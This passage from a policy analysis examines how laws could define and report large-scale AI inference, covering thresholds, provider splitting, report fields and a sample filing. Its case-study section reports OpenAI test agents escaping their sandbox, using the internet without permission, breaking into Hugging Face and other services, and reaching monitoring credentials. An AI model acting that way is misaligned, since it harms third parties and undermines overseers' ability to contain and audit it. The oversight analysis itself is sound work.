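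The threshold does not address the opposite problem, in which a customer splits its rentals among several providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud firms, 7,000 in all, without putting any firm over the limit. Each firm's records would be accurate, but none would show the total. An authority that received regular reports from all ten could add them up, which is a fair argument for combining a licensing rule with a reporting duty.

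Lawyers also dispute BIS's current claim that the 2023 restriction on exporting chips "for an entity" in China already covered renting out the chips' computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 applying the restriction to Chinese companies worldwide. Under that guidance a Chinese company's office in Singapore counts as Chinese, but this does not settle whether renting computing power to the office is the same as exporting chips to it. A firm that applies for a licence to continue an old service therefore risks describing to BIS a service that BIS considers to have been unlawful all along.

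BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that widely cited advice and an apparent expansion of the authority BIS claims under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The argument for the rule is that the licence formally concerns the chips, which are subject to US export law, and that governments have long restricted what buyers may do with controlled goods. The argument against it is that no goods move when a cloud firm takes on a new customer, and calling the change a transfer may not be enough to turn a service into an export.

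The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would address this by giving BIS authority over remote access. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. Challengers could now use that against the agency in court. In November 2026, WilmerHale still described the Act as proposed. Like H.R. 9183, it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

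BIS is taking public comments on the rule for 60 days from publication, until 18 January 2027. That day is a federal holiday, which is presumably why Morrison Foerster gives the deadline as 19 January. The comment period does not suspend the rule. As of early December, BIS does not appear to have issued guidance on the undefined volume or on adding customers together. Unless it does so soon, firms with existing Chinese customers will have to decide whether to apply without knowing how BIS counts.

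## Defining large-scale inference

A reporting law for "large-scale" inference must define the term with a quantity, a unit and usually a time period. Lawmakers could measure computing capacity, operations, tokens, users, electrical power or money, and the same service can look very large by one measure and modest by another. The remote-access rule raises a similar problem, because it does not settle whether a customer that uses a twentieth of a cluster has access to all of it.

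### Why inference has no natural total

The total number of operations in a training run is fixed once the run ends, however many people later use the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, so the number of operations per second (OP/s) corresponds to the car's speed.

A deployed model keeps performing operations for as long as anybody uses it, so its lifetime total will eventually pass any threshold. A firm that rents 1,000 H100s and gets a quarter of their rated speed would take nearly 13 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in Executive Order 14110. It would reach that total even if its service never grew.

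A threshold for inference has to be based on either a service's computing capacity or the number of operations it performs in a set period, such as a month. Capacity is how much the service could compute, regardless of how much it does. A retailer that keeps 5,000 accelerators for the Christmas rush and leaves most of them idle in February has the same capacity in December and February but performs far fewer operations in February.

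Averaging usage over a month or a quarter seems a reasonable compromise, and it matches how providers already bill their customers. A daily total would catch a service that was busy only on the day of a product launch, while a yearly total could leave a fast-growing service unreported for months.

### From tokens to chips

Converting between units takes several assumptions, which are easiest to see in an example. A hypothetical service processes 10¹² (one trillion) tokens a day, counting both prompts and answers. Its model has 200 billion active parameters, meaning the parameters it uses for each token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time.) Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so:

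10¹² tokens × 200 billion parameters × 2 operations = 4 × 10²³ operations a day

Spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ OP/s. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ OP/s on 16-bit numbers, so about 4,600 of them could do the work if they all ran at their rated speed around the clock.

In practice, chips run well below their rated speed. Operators keep spare chips for busy hours, and a chip generating an answer one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Utilisation here means the share of the rated speed that a service gets from its chips over the whole day. At 25% utilisation, the service needs about 18,500 H100s.

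Training runs can achieve higher utilization. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Heim and Egan (2023) assumed 40% utilization and calculated that 48,000 H100s would need 60 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The example service has fewer than half as many chips and would pass that total after 250 days. In a full year, it would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

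The service has about 25 times the computing power of the remote-access rule's threshold, which is 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s). It has less than a fifth of Executive Order 14110's cluster threshold, which is 10²⁰ OP/s (100,000 H100s at this chip rating). Under the same assumptions, 12 million TPP could process about 40 billion tokens a day, and 10²⁰ OP/s could process about 5.4 trillion.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the number of chips a long way, even though the service still handles a trillion tokens a day:

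| Change to the example | Operations a day | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 × 10²³ | 18,500 |
| Utilisation of 50% | 4 × 10²³ | 9,300 |
| Utilisation of 10% | 4 × 10²³ | 46,300 |
| 20 billion active parameters | 4 × 10²² | 1,850 |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 2 × 10²⁴ | 92,600 |
| Prompt caching for 60% of tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ | 7,400 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 × 10²³ | 9,300 |

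Prompt caching saves work when many requests begin with the same text, such as a retailer's standing instructions to its assistant. The service processes that text once, stores the intermediate results and reuses them. The table's prompt caching row assumes that 800 billion of the trillion tokens are prompt tokens and that stored results cover three quarters of those. The last row reflects the H100's higher rated speed on 8-bit numbers.

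The changes also compound. With 20 billion active parameters, prompt caching and 50% utilisation, the service would need about 370 H100s, half of the remote-access rule's threshold. With a trillion active parameters, no caching and 10% utilisation, it would need about 230,000, more than twice the threshold in the executive order. The real range is probably wider, because the estimate of two operations per parameter omits the work of relating each token to the text before it, which grows with prompt length.

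### How the units compare

Each unit appears in a different firm's records, and how a fixed threshold becomes outdated depends on the unit. The table gives the size of the example service in every unit.

| Unit | Who can measure it | The example service | What happens to a fixed threshold over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Hardware operator | 18,500 H100s, or about 300 million TPP | Covers more firms as chips improve |
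| Operations | Hardware operator (maximum); whoever runs the model (estimate of actual use) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ a month | Covers more firms, though efficient software slows this |
| Tokens | Whoever runs the model | 30 trillion a month | Covers more firms, probably fastest |
| Users | Whoever runs the app or holds the accounts | Perhaps 100,000, perhaps a billion | Changes with adoption more than with technology |
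| Power | Building or hardware operator | About 30 megawatts | Misses more inference as chips improve |
| Spending | Buyer and seller | About $67 million a month at 2023 prices | Misses more inference if prices fall |

Capacity is the easiest for a provider to measure, because its bills already show the chips and hours. The provider does not need to know the model, utilisation or number of tokens. Heim and Egan add that customers of rented accelerators do not usually share a chip.

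If a law measures capacity, TPP is a better unit than OP/s. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but multiplying by the bit length gives a TPP of about 16,000 in both cases. A threshold in OP/s has to specify the number format, or a firm could halve its reported capacity by reporting 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones.

Any capacity measure counts idle chips as busy and training as inference. It also leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip generates output. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore serve quite different numbers of users.

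The number of operations is a closer measure of the work a service has done, but chip-hours give only the maximum number the chips could have performed. The 18,500 H100s in the example could perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day, four times what the service uses. A law would have to specify whether it means the maximum or the actual figure. The maximum is effectively a measure of capacity, since it multiplies the same chips by the hours rented. Calculating the actual figure requires measurements that some providers don't collect, and that figure would fall when a service adopted caching, even if just as many people relied on it.

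Tokens are a familiar unit because AI companies bill by them, but the computation per token varies. In the example, a token takes 50 times as much computation with a trillion active parameters as with 20 billion. Models also split text differently, so the same document can produce more tokens in one model than in another. Multiplying tokens by active parameters would fix much of this, but outsiders often don't know how many parameters a commercial model uses, and an IaaS provider has no token count.

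A site's power use is hard to hide, but it depends on efficiency as well as the volume of inference. With the servers and cooling assumed earlier, the 18,500 H100s would draw about 30 megawatts, well below the 50-megawatt threshold in H.R. 9183. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day from a single site could therefore be exempt from a reporting duty based on that threshold, while a much less efficient service handling the same volume would have to report.

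Spending can be used to measure inference when the compute is billed. At the $5 an hour that Heim and Egan assumed for an H100 in 2023, the example service would cost about $2.2 million a day. But a developer that uses its own chips pays no rental price, and large customers negotiate discounts or pay for capacity they don't use.

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, the final version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that both took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million in compute. As computation gets cheaper, the cost test would exclude small developers whom the operations test alone would cover. An inference threshold could also combine the two tests, but it would then require two measurements.

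How quickly a threshold goes out of date depends on growth. As a rough guide, Epoch AI estimates that the world's raw computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, a firm at a tenth of the capacity threshold would cross it in under two and a half years, even if it grew no faster than its competitors. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold, partly because of better software. If token volumes grew that fast, a firm at a tenth of a token threshold would reach it in about eighteen months.

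Training thresholds have the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the compute used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold stays fixed until it is amended. The AI Act allows updates but sets no formula for them. A law on inference could set one, for example by defining the threshold as a share of the country's total AI computing capacity and recalculating it every year. That would keep the number of reporting firms fairly stable, but firms would find it harder to predict whether they would be covered.

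For compute providers, the most practical trigger is probably the average TPP available to a customer, or to the provider's own AI service, over a month or quarter. This measure is crude and would include training. But providers can calculate it from existing records, and auditors can check it against the number of chips in the building.

### User counts and the EU's Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria that the European Commission can apply when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. Only one concerns compute, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out. Among the user criteria, point (f) presumes high market impact at 10,000 registered business users, and point (g) is the number of registered end users, with no threshold.

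Under point (f), a business counts once it has registered and has access, even if it never sends a request, and a bank with 50,000 employees counts the same as a corner shop. The presumption covers only the impact on the market, so the Commission would still have to consider the other criteria and take a decision before the heavier duties applied.

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether reach alone is enough. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says a model should count as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Annex XIII also favours this broader reading, since it refers to "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to the Act's main test. But the Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reads Article 51, which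 sets out the classification, as requiring those capabilities. A Commission decision based only on the number of users would probably be challenged in court.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to make the criterion usable. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, whether through its developer's own app or through software that connects to it. Developers above certain thresholds would report their monthly users to the authority. The study is concerned with bias. A chat assistant that slightly favours one political position has little effect on any one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use it, even if the model is not especially capable. The number of users is therefore the right measure for that risk.

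The number of users is a poor measure of computation. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day would have a billion users if each person used 1,000 tokens a day, but only 100,000 if its customers were programmers whose coding agents each processed 10 million. A model that a company used only internally might have a few thousand users and still occupy an entire data centre.

Cloud firms would also struggle to count users, since even a managed model service usually knows only its business customers. If one person uses the same model through a bank's app and a travel agent's app, neither company can tell that the other is counting the same person. Röttger and colleagues wanted a measure that developers could check fairly easily, and they gave developers the reporting duty, which seems right.

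User numbers could still supplement a compute-based duty. A draft AI law that Chinese scholars published in 2024 listed "compute, parameters, or scale of use" as alternative grounds for stricter rules on a model. An authority could take the same approach by having providers report compute and developers or app makers report users.

### Counting all the compute behind a model

Some researchers would count training and inference compute together rather than give inference its own threshold. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues argue that any measure of a model's performance should include inference compute, because leaving it out underestimates what the model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how a law might count all the compute used to develop and deploy a model when deciding whether it is a frontier model. Cloud providers would watch for inference that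 exceeded the model's training compute by a set amount and report it to regulators, unless the user was trusted or had authorisation.

The proposal could mean two very different things, depending on whose inference the provider adds up. More computation per answer can make a model more capable, but the total across all answers mostly measures its popularity. If the provider adds up everyone's use, nearly every successful model will eventually cross the threshold. The example service would take 250 days to match the training compute of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. A smaller model with 20 billion active parameters, trained with 10²⁴ operations and serving the same number of tokens, would take 25 days to match its own, so the rule would flag the weaker model ten times sooner.

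If the provider instead measures the compute one customer uses on one problem, almost nothing will reach the threshold. Ord's example of very heavy inference on a single problem used about 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of a 10²⁶-operation training run. A regulator interested in capability would need a much lower threshold per task, and the provider would need to know where one task ends and the next begins.

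The provider would also need to know which model its customer is running and how much compute went into training it. An IaaS provider ordinarily knows neither. If a developer serves its model through three cloud firms, only the developer can add up the total inference compute, and nobody can do so for an open-weight model. Caputo acknowledges that the scheme would be more intrusive than counting training compute and that it might not work, since dangerous uses may not need unusual amounts of computation.

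Ord suggests a different way to fix training thresholds. A law could cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, plus smaller ones, perhaps above 10²⁴, that developers have trained to benefit from heavy inference. The rule would apply to the model, so it would not require tracking every use, though Ord concedes that it would be more complex and have fewer clear boundaries. Developers could apply it because they know how they trained their models, but compute providers could not.

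So a combined total is a bad trigger for a provider's report. An authority that wants the total can add up the figures itself once providers have reported their customers' computing and developers have reported their training runs.

### Splitting work to stay below the threshold

Bank customers who want to avoid a report on a $15,000 cash deposit sometimes split it into two deposits of $7,500. This is called structuring, and US law makes it a crime even if the money was obtained legally. Heim and Egan expect AI developers to try to avoid reporting in a similar way, by spreading their workloads across several cloud firms.

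A company can easily split its inference requests among several providers, and it may do so for ordinary reasons such as price, reliability or a shortage of chips. Using several providers is not evidence of evasion, and a law that treated it as such would catch most large AI companies.

The simplest form of splitting, opening several accounts with one provider, only evades a per-account threshold. If the threshold applies to a managed service as a whole, a trillion tokens a day count the same whether they come from ten accounts or ten thousand. This is a good reason to count a service's total first and then break it down by customer.

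Where the threshold applies to customers, the law must specify which accounts to count together, usually those under common ownership. A group that rents 600 accelerators through each of four subsidiaries would then count as one customer with 2,400. Heim and Egan recommend that providers collect the names of their customers' key personnel and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, to make shell companies less useful. The law would also need to cover accounts that one company opens on another's behalf, because a cooperative supplier or friendly start-up may have different owners and so fall outside the ownership test.

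These checks suit customers who rent accelerators by the thousand. Ansari points out that customer checks for training usually concern a few large, identifiable companies with long-running jobs, whereas inference arrives as huge numbers of small requests, often generated by software. A managed service that tried to identify the ultimate owner of every small account would do a lot of work for little information. It could instead check only accounts above a modest volume and groups of accounts that share payment details or behave alike.

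Ownership checks at one provider don't reveal work that a customer has sent to another, so finding it requires combining the providers' records. Heim and Egan propose that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold, and suggest a technique called private set intersection, which lets several parties compare lists and learn only which entries they have in common. Each provider would encrypt a list of its near-threshold customers. If the same company appeared on two lists, both providers would find out, but neither would see the rest of the other's list.

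An authority that already received reports could do this more simply by requiring providers to notify it of customers above a lower threshold and adding up the amounts itself. The lower this notice threshold is, the more providers a customer needs to avoid it. If it is 80% of the main threshold, a customer can avoid it by splitting its work evenly between two providers. At 50% the customer needs three, and at 10% it needs eleven, with eleven contracts to negotiate and eleven sets of machines to manage. Heim and Egan suggest levels of 50% and 80%, but as warnings for the customer's own provider, and neither would reveal a customer that split its work equally among three.

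They also recommend that the US government collect figures every six months on how much compute American cloud firms supply to each region of the world. These totals do not identify anyone, but a sharp rise in small rentals from one country could suggest that customers there are splitting their work.

A low notice threshold is practical only if the main threshold is high. Ten per cent of 12 million TPP is about 75 H100s, which a university department or a small start-up might rent, so providers would report many customers of no interest to the authority. Ten per cent of 10²⁰ OP/s is about 10,000 H100s. Few customers rent that many, and their providers would know them well, since Heim and Egan reported in 2023 that renting even 512 accelerators usually required a negotiation.

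## What a report would contain and which decisions it would serve

A provider must report to the authority once a customer or service passes the threshold. Providers hold so much data that a form covering all of it would be long and mostly useless. One test for including a field is whether a different answer would change what an official does next.

### The decisions

Some decisions concern a country's computing as a whole. A ministry deciding whether to fund a public cluster for universities, or estimating how many businesses would suffer if one provider failed, needs totals by region, sector and type of work, but not customers' names. Heim and colleagues suggest collecting anonymised usage statistics for this purpose, partly to see who lacks access to large-scale computing.

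An inspector who can visit ten companies a year has to choose which ten. Heim and colleagues compare this to selective tax audits, and suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. To choose, the inspector needs to know each company's name, owner, size and growth rate, and whether it serves the public. The inspector would probably start with a large user that nobody in the office has heard of.

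Officials can check a developer's filings against a provider's only if both cover the same legal entity and dates and use the same unit. If a developer reports accelerator-hours for January to March and its cloud provider reports average TPP for the year, officials can't tell whether the two filings agree.

In an emergency, officials need to reach somebody who can stop a system within the hour. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Varona, 2026, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Such an order has to go to a particular company, and officials could enforce it more easily if they knew where the machines were.

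Finally, an authority might want to detect undeclared deployments. If a company's use of accelerators stays high for months after its last known training run, an official has a reason to ask what the company is using them for. A stolen model is much harder to spot. A thief would need about a terabyte of accelerator memory to run a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so two servers with eight H100s each would be enough to serve a small number of users. Those 16 H100s are about a fiftieth of the remote-access rule's threshold and would fall below any sensible definition of large-scale inference. Reports could help only if the thief offered the model to many people. Even then, the only clue would be a new customer with thousands of accelerators and no obvious model of its own.

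### The fields

Billing data are the hardest for a customer to falsify. Heim and colleagues note that customers could disguise some hardware measurements, though doing so would probably slow their work. The table applies these points to a provider that rents out machines. "Deployer only" marks the fields that such a provider cannot fill in from its own records, although a managed model service would at least know the model's name.

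| Field | Source | Reliability | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and owner | Account records, checked against company registers | Fair; shell companies can hide the owner | Inspections, matching filings |
| Contact point | Customer, with a test call by the provider | Good while somebody keeps it current | Emergencies |
| Capacity and hours | Billing | High | All the decisions |
| Location | Provider's equipment records | High for machines, poor for users | Mapping, emergencies |
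| Share used for inference | Customer's declaration, compared with telemetry | Moderate | Mapping, checking filings |
| Model name and version | Deployer only | Depends on honesty | Checking filings, emergencies |
| Internal or external use | Deployer only | Depends on honesty | Inspections |
| Sector | Deployer only, beyond the customer's own line of business | Rough | Mapping |
| Autonomous agents with internet access | Deployer only | Shows what the deployer intended | Inspections |
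| Safeguards | Deployer only | Low without an inspection | Inspections |
| Growth since the last report | Calculation from earlier reports | High for a single provider | Inspections, undeclared deployments |

To identify customers, Egan and Heim suggest that providers collect proof of incorporation, a tax number, lists of directors, and the birth dates and home addresses of the company's owners. Most of this can stay in the provider's files. The authority needs the legal name, the ultimate parent and an official registration number, which would let it recognise the same company in several providers' reports. Egan and Heim also argue that providers should make sure a real legal entity is behind each account, because an AI model might try to rent computing power for itself.

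The contact point is the easiest field to fill in and possibly the most useful in an emergency. It should be a telephone number where the provider can reach someone at the customer, even at night, who has the authority to stop a workload. The provider should call the number once a quarter to check that it is still current. It should also list its own number in case the customer doesn't answer.

Average capacity is a reasonable trigger for the reporting duty, but it can mislead in the report itself. A company that rents 20,000 H100s for one week and nothing for the rest of the quarter averages about 1,500. The report should therefore also give peak capacity, total hours and chip type.

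The report should list capacity by site, because a provider knows where its machines are, while requests may move between sites from one minute to the next. Other companies may soon hold data that could confirm those locations. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a House committee passed in 2026, would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips, according to Mondaq. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that Nvidia already requires partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status. It is unclear what a government could obtain from that system.

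A form for reporting the share of compute used for inference would leave out much of what developers do if it had only one box for training and one for inference. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026), a method for estimating emissions from AI use, cites Epoch AI's estimates that the final training runs of released models used 9.6% of research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to other development work, such as experiments and discarded runs.

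Four categories would work better: serving outside users, staff use of finished models, building and testing models, and everything else. The instructions would have to specify where tests of finished models belong, because they run as inference but are done for development. The customer would declare the split. The provider could compare it with its own measurements and with how the customer asked for the chips to be linked, which Egan and Heim say tends to differ by purpose. The accuracy of the provider's measurements is a separate problem. Providers may soon have more of this information anyway. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the remote-access rule to make suppliers and operators look more closely at how customers use their capacity.

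The model's name and version would let an official connect a provider's report to a developer's risk filing. If a developer found a dangerous flaw in one version, officials could look up the large services that ran it. But officials could not be sure the name was accurate, because a dishonest deployer might lie about the model, as Ansari notes, and proving a model's identity is difficult. Models that a company uses only internally may have no public name, so the form should accept a code name as long as the company uses the same one in its other filings.

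Only the deployer can reliably say whether a model serves people outside its organization. Providers also can't reliably identify the sector in which a model is used. Knowing that many hospitals depend on one provider would be useful, and a managed service can classify its direct customers by line of business. But if the hospitals buy their assistant from a software company, the service would record the use as software. Sector figures would therefore be adequate for little beyond rough national totals.

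A report could estimate how much computing goes to agents that act without a person approving each step, and list the outside systems those agents can reach. A yes-or-no question about autonomous agents with internet access would be nearly useless, because almost every company with a coding assistant would answer yes. Even a careful answer would describe what the deployer meant to allow, and the agents may do more than that.

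To report on safeguards, the deployer could refer to the risk filing it already makes under a law such as SB 53 and list any large workload that runs with its usual safeguards switched off. An open-ended question about safeguards would mostly produce reassurance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that hardware could one day produce receipts showing that particular safeguards were in place. For now, officials would have to trust the deployer or inspect it.

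The report doesn't need a field for growth, because the authority can calculate it from earlier reports. A short explanation would help when, for example, a customer's capacity has doubled, because the customer may only have moved its work from another provider.

Only the deployer can fill in much of this report, so the law would need two linked filings. Heim and colleagues' idea of having the provider check the customer's declaration works for a broad split of hours. It works less well for information about unreleased models and safeguards, because the provider can't check that information and might want it for competitive reasons if it has its own AI products. The customer could give the provider the split and send the rest straight to the authority, using the provider's account number to link the two filings.

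### Timing and level of detail

Existing and proposed duties range from monthly reports under the remote-access rule to yearly ones under H.R. 9183. If a company started a large deployment on 2 January 2027 and providers had 15 days to file after each period ended, the authority would hear about it by 15 February under a monthly duty, by 15 April under a quarterly one, and by 15 January 2028 under a yearly one. All three are soon enough for mapping. Quarterly reports are probably soon enough for planning inspections, and they match the quarterly risk summaries that developers file in California and New York. Even monthly reports would be far too slow for an emergency.

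If providers had to file a report when a customer passes the threshold, officials would learn of the customer sooner than through regular reports, possibly before the deployment starts. Egan and Heim note that customers often specify their total compute when they sign the contract, so the law could require a notice then. But officials couldn't learn from a single notice whether the customer later left or increased its compute use tenfold, so it can only supplement regular reports.

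Incident reports depend on the reporting company being able to recognise the incident. A provider can recognise an attack that comes from its machines or a complaint from another company, but it usually can't tell that a customer's model has done something its developer didn't intend. The deployer is much more likely to notice, so it should have to report such incidents, within something like the 24 hours that NIS2 allows for an early warning.

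Quarterly reports, a notice when a large new customer signs, and urgent incident reports would together serve most of the decisions without monthly reports.

The authority also has to decide whether to collect figures for each firm or only totals. Totals by region and sector are enough for mapping. Providers could calculate them and keep firms' names until an official had legal grounds to ask for them. This would fit Heim and colleagues' preference for leaving most detailed information with the provider. But an official can't use totals to find a customer that has split its work among providers. Totals also count the same accelerators twice when one provider rents them from another. They may also reveal a firm's use. If one laboratory rents 80% of a region's accelerators, anyone who knows that can estimate its use from the regional figure.

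The authority would do better to collect figures for each firm and publish only totals, much as the EU does with its data-centre reports. According to Broadband Breakfast, H.R. 9183 would instead put each operator's report online, except for confidential commercial information. That may suit data on water and electricity use, but a public list of AI customers and their capacity would reveal much more about their business.

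### A sample filing

Marlstone Cloud and Pellworth AI are invented companies. Marlstone has data centres in Rotterdam and Groningen and rents accelerators to Pellworth, a developer. The last three entries come from Pellworth's own filing to the authority.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
| Customer | Pellworth AI, registered in the Netherlands; parent company in Delaware |
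| Contact | Duty engineer, day and night; Marlstone tested the number on 12 March |
| Average capacity | 24,000 H100s (384 million TPP) |
| Peak capacity | 30,000 H100s |
| Accelerator-hours | 51.8 million |
| Average capacity by site | 16,000 H100s in Rotterdam, 8,000 in Groningen |
| Declared use | 55% outside users, 10% staff use, 30% building and testing, 5% other |
| Provider's check | Consistent with measurements in Rotterdam; no measurements in Groningen, where Pellworth rents bare machines |
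| Average capacity in the previous quarter | 15,000 H100s |
| Models (from the deployer) | Pell-3, released; one unreleased model under a code name |
| Agents (from the deployer) | A coding assistant that can open websites |
| Safeguards switched off (from the deployer) | One internal test |

An official could tell whom to call and which two buildings to visit. Pellworth is clearly a large user, with 32 times the remote-access rule's capacity threshold. The official could also estimate the most training that could have taken place. At the 40% utilisation that Heim and Egan assumed for training, all the accelerators together could have performed about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the quarter. So Pellworth almost certainly did not carry out an entire run of 10²⁶ operations at Marlstone in those three months, whatever it declared.

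The official could not rule out a training run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The 8,000 accelerators in Groningen alone could have performed about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Marlstone has no measurements of what they were doing. The declared 30% for building and testing would also have been enough if most of it went into one run. The official could check whether Pellworth had notified the European Commission of a model above the threshold, and ask about Groningen if it hadn't.

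The official would learn much less about Pellworth's users. Pellworth reports that about 13,200 accelerators served outside users. Under the assumptions used earlier, they could process around 0.7 trillion tokens a day with a model of 200 billion active parameters, or ten times as many with a model of 20 billion. Neither figure gives the number of users. The 60% rise in capacity might come from new customers, longer answers or the end of a contract with another cloud firm. The internal test with safeguards switched off might be a routine exercise or the most dangerous thing the company did that quarter, and the official would have to ask Pellworth which.

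### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how this would work in practice. OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities when the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

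The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI staff found the evidence in their own logs on the weekend of 18 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July.

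If the two-part filing had been law and OpenAI had run the test on rented machines, the report for April to June would have been due on 15 July, after the 15 days allowed for filing. The break-in ended two days before that. The latest report on file during the break-in would have covered January to March, and it would have listed OpenAI as one of the largest users of AI computing, which was already well known.

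A monthly report wouldn't have helped much either, because the test was probably too small to notice. OpenAI says the models used a "substantial amount of inference compute" to reach the internet, but gives no figure. The company's total power at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 GW, enough to run more than a million H100s, including the servers and cooling assumed earlier. If the test had used 10,000 H100s for a week, it would have accounted for about 0.2% of the company's accelerator-hours that month.

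The fields that only the deployer can fill in would have been more informative, though the one on internet access would have been misleading. OpenAI could truthfully have written that the agents in this test had no access, because the test environment gave them no direct connection. The entry on safeguards would have been the most useful. It would have disclosed that OpenAI had switched off the filters its public products use to block high-risk hacking, to measure what the models could do. An official who saw that entry could have asked how OpenAI was containing the test. But laboratories have good reasons to run such tests, and the entry wouldn't have shown that the containment was weak.

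A duty to report incidents would have been more likely to produce a warning. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a month earlier, another internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. If developers had been required to report such access within 24 hours, OpenAI would have had to file in late May, about six weeks before the break-in.

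That assumes staff would have recognised the event as reportable. The on-call staff in June judged what they saw to be minor, so a duty to report "serious" incidents might not have led to a report. Unauthorised internet access is a clearer trigger, though it would also cover many harmless cases. A compute provider could not have filed this report, since it would have seen only a customer's network traffic.

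Axios reports that, in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also broken into real systems during testing before release. This is a good reason to list internal testing separately instead of including it in a total for research and development.

Provider records would have been more useful after the break-in. Modal, a cloud platform for AI work, was one of the companies whose services the agents used. In *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, Modal traced the activity to one customer's application and said that no other customer's work was affected. But the application was open to anyone on the internet and its owner wasn't the attacker, so the identity checks that Egan and Heim recommend would not have helped.

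An investigator would have needed connection records, perhaps from several companies in turn, to get from Modal's customer to OpenAI. By OpenAI's count, its models accessed four accounts on four services during the incident. A current list of providers' contact points would have let investigators ask for those records within hours, and they might have identified OpenAI before 20 July. They might also have reached another innocent customer and got no further. Until investigators identified OpenAI, the proposed power to order a shutdown would have been little use, because the government would not have known whom to order. OpenAI took about five days after the break-in to realise that its agents were responsible.

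Provider records could also have supported a broader investigation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report also covers warnings from May and June and a breach of the company's internal systems on 19 July. Records from OpenAI's cloud providers could show which machines the tests used, when they started and stopped, and roughly how much data left the site. An investigator could use these records to check a timeline longer than the period OpenAI chose, but would still need OpenAI's logs to learn what the agents did.

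The July breach also shows why it is useful for a second company to keep records. Axios reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read credentials for its security monitoring tool. Agents with that access might be able to alter the logs investigators need. They would find it harder to alter a cloud firm's billing records, which are in another company's systems.

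Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Cloud providers set their own retention periods for detailed measurements, so investigators would have to send them similar requests quickly. A reporting law could make preservation automatic. Once the authority declared an incident, every provider that supplied the company would have to keep its usage and network records for a fixed period before and after. In the Hugging Face case, three months in each direction would have covered the warnings in May and the breach on 19 July.

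## Telling inference from training and measuring its volume

In the sample filing, Pellworth declared that 65% of its computing was inference, and Marlstone checked this against its own measurements. This check would require two techniques. Workload classification uses measurements to identify what kind of job is running, without reading the customer's code or data. Compute accounting estimates how many operations the customer used. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that both were likely to be feasible for very large jobs, but they had little direct evidence on telling training from inference. Three studies published in 2026 provide some, though none took measurements in a working data centre with thousands of accelerators.

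### Why training and serving look different

A large training run repeats the same cycle, typically about once a second. In the forward pass, the accelerators run the model on a batch of data. In the backward pass, they calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. They then exchange these results over the network and update the parameters. Every accelerator has to wait for the slowest, so they all pause together.

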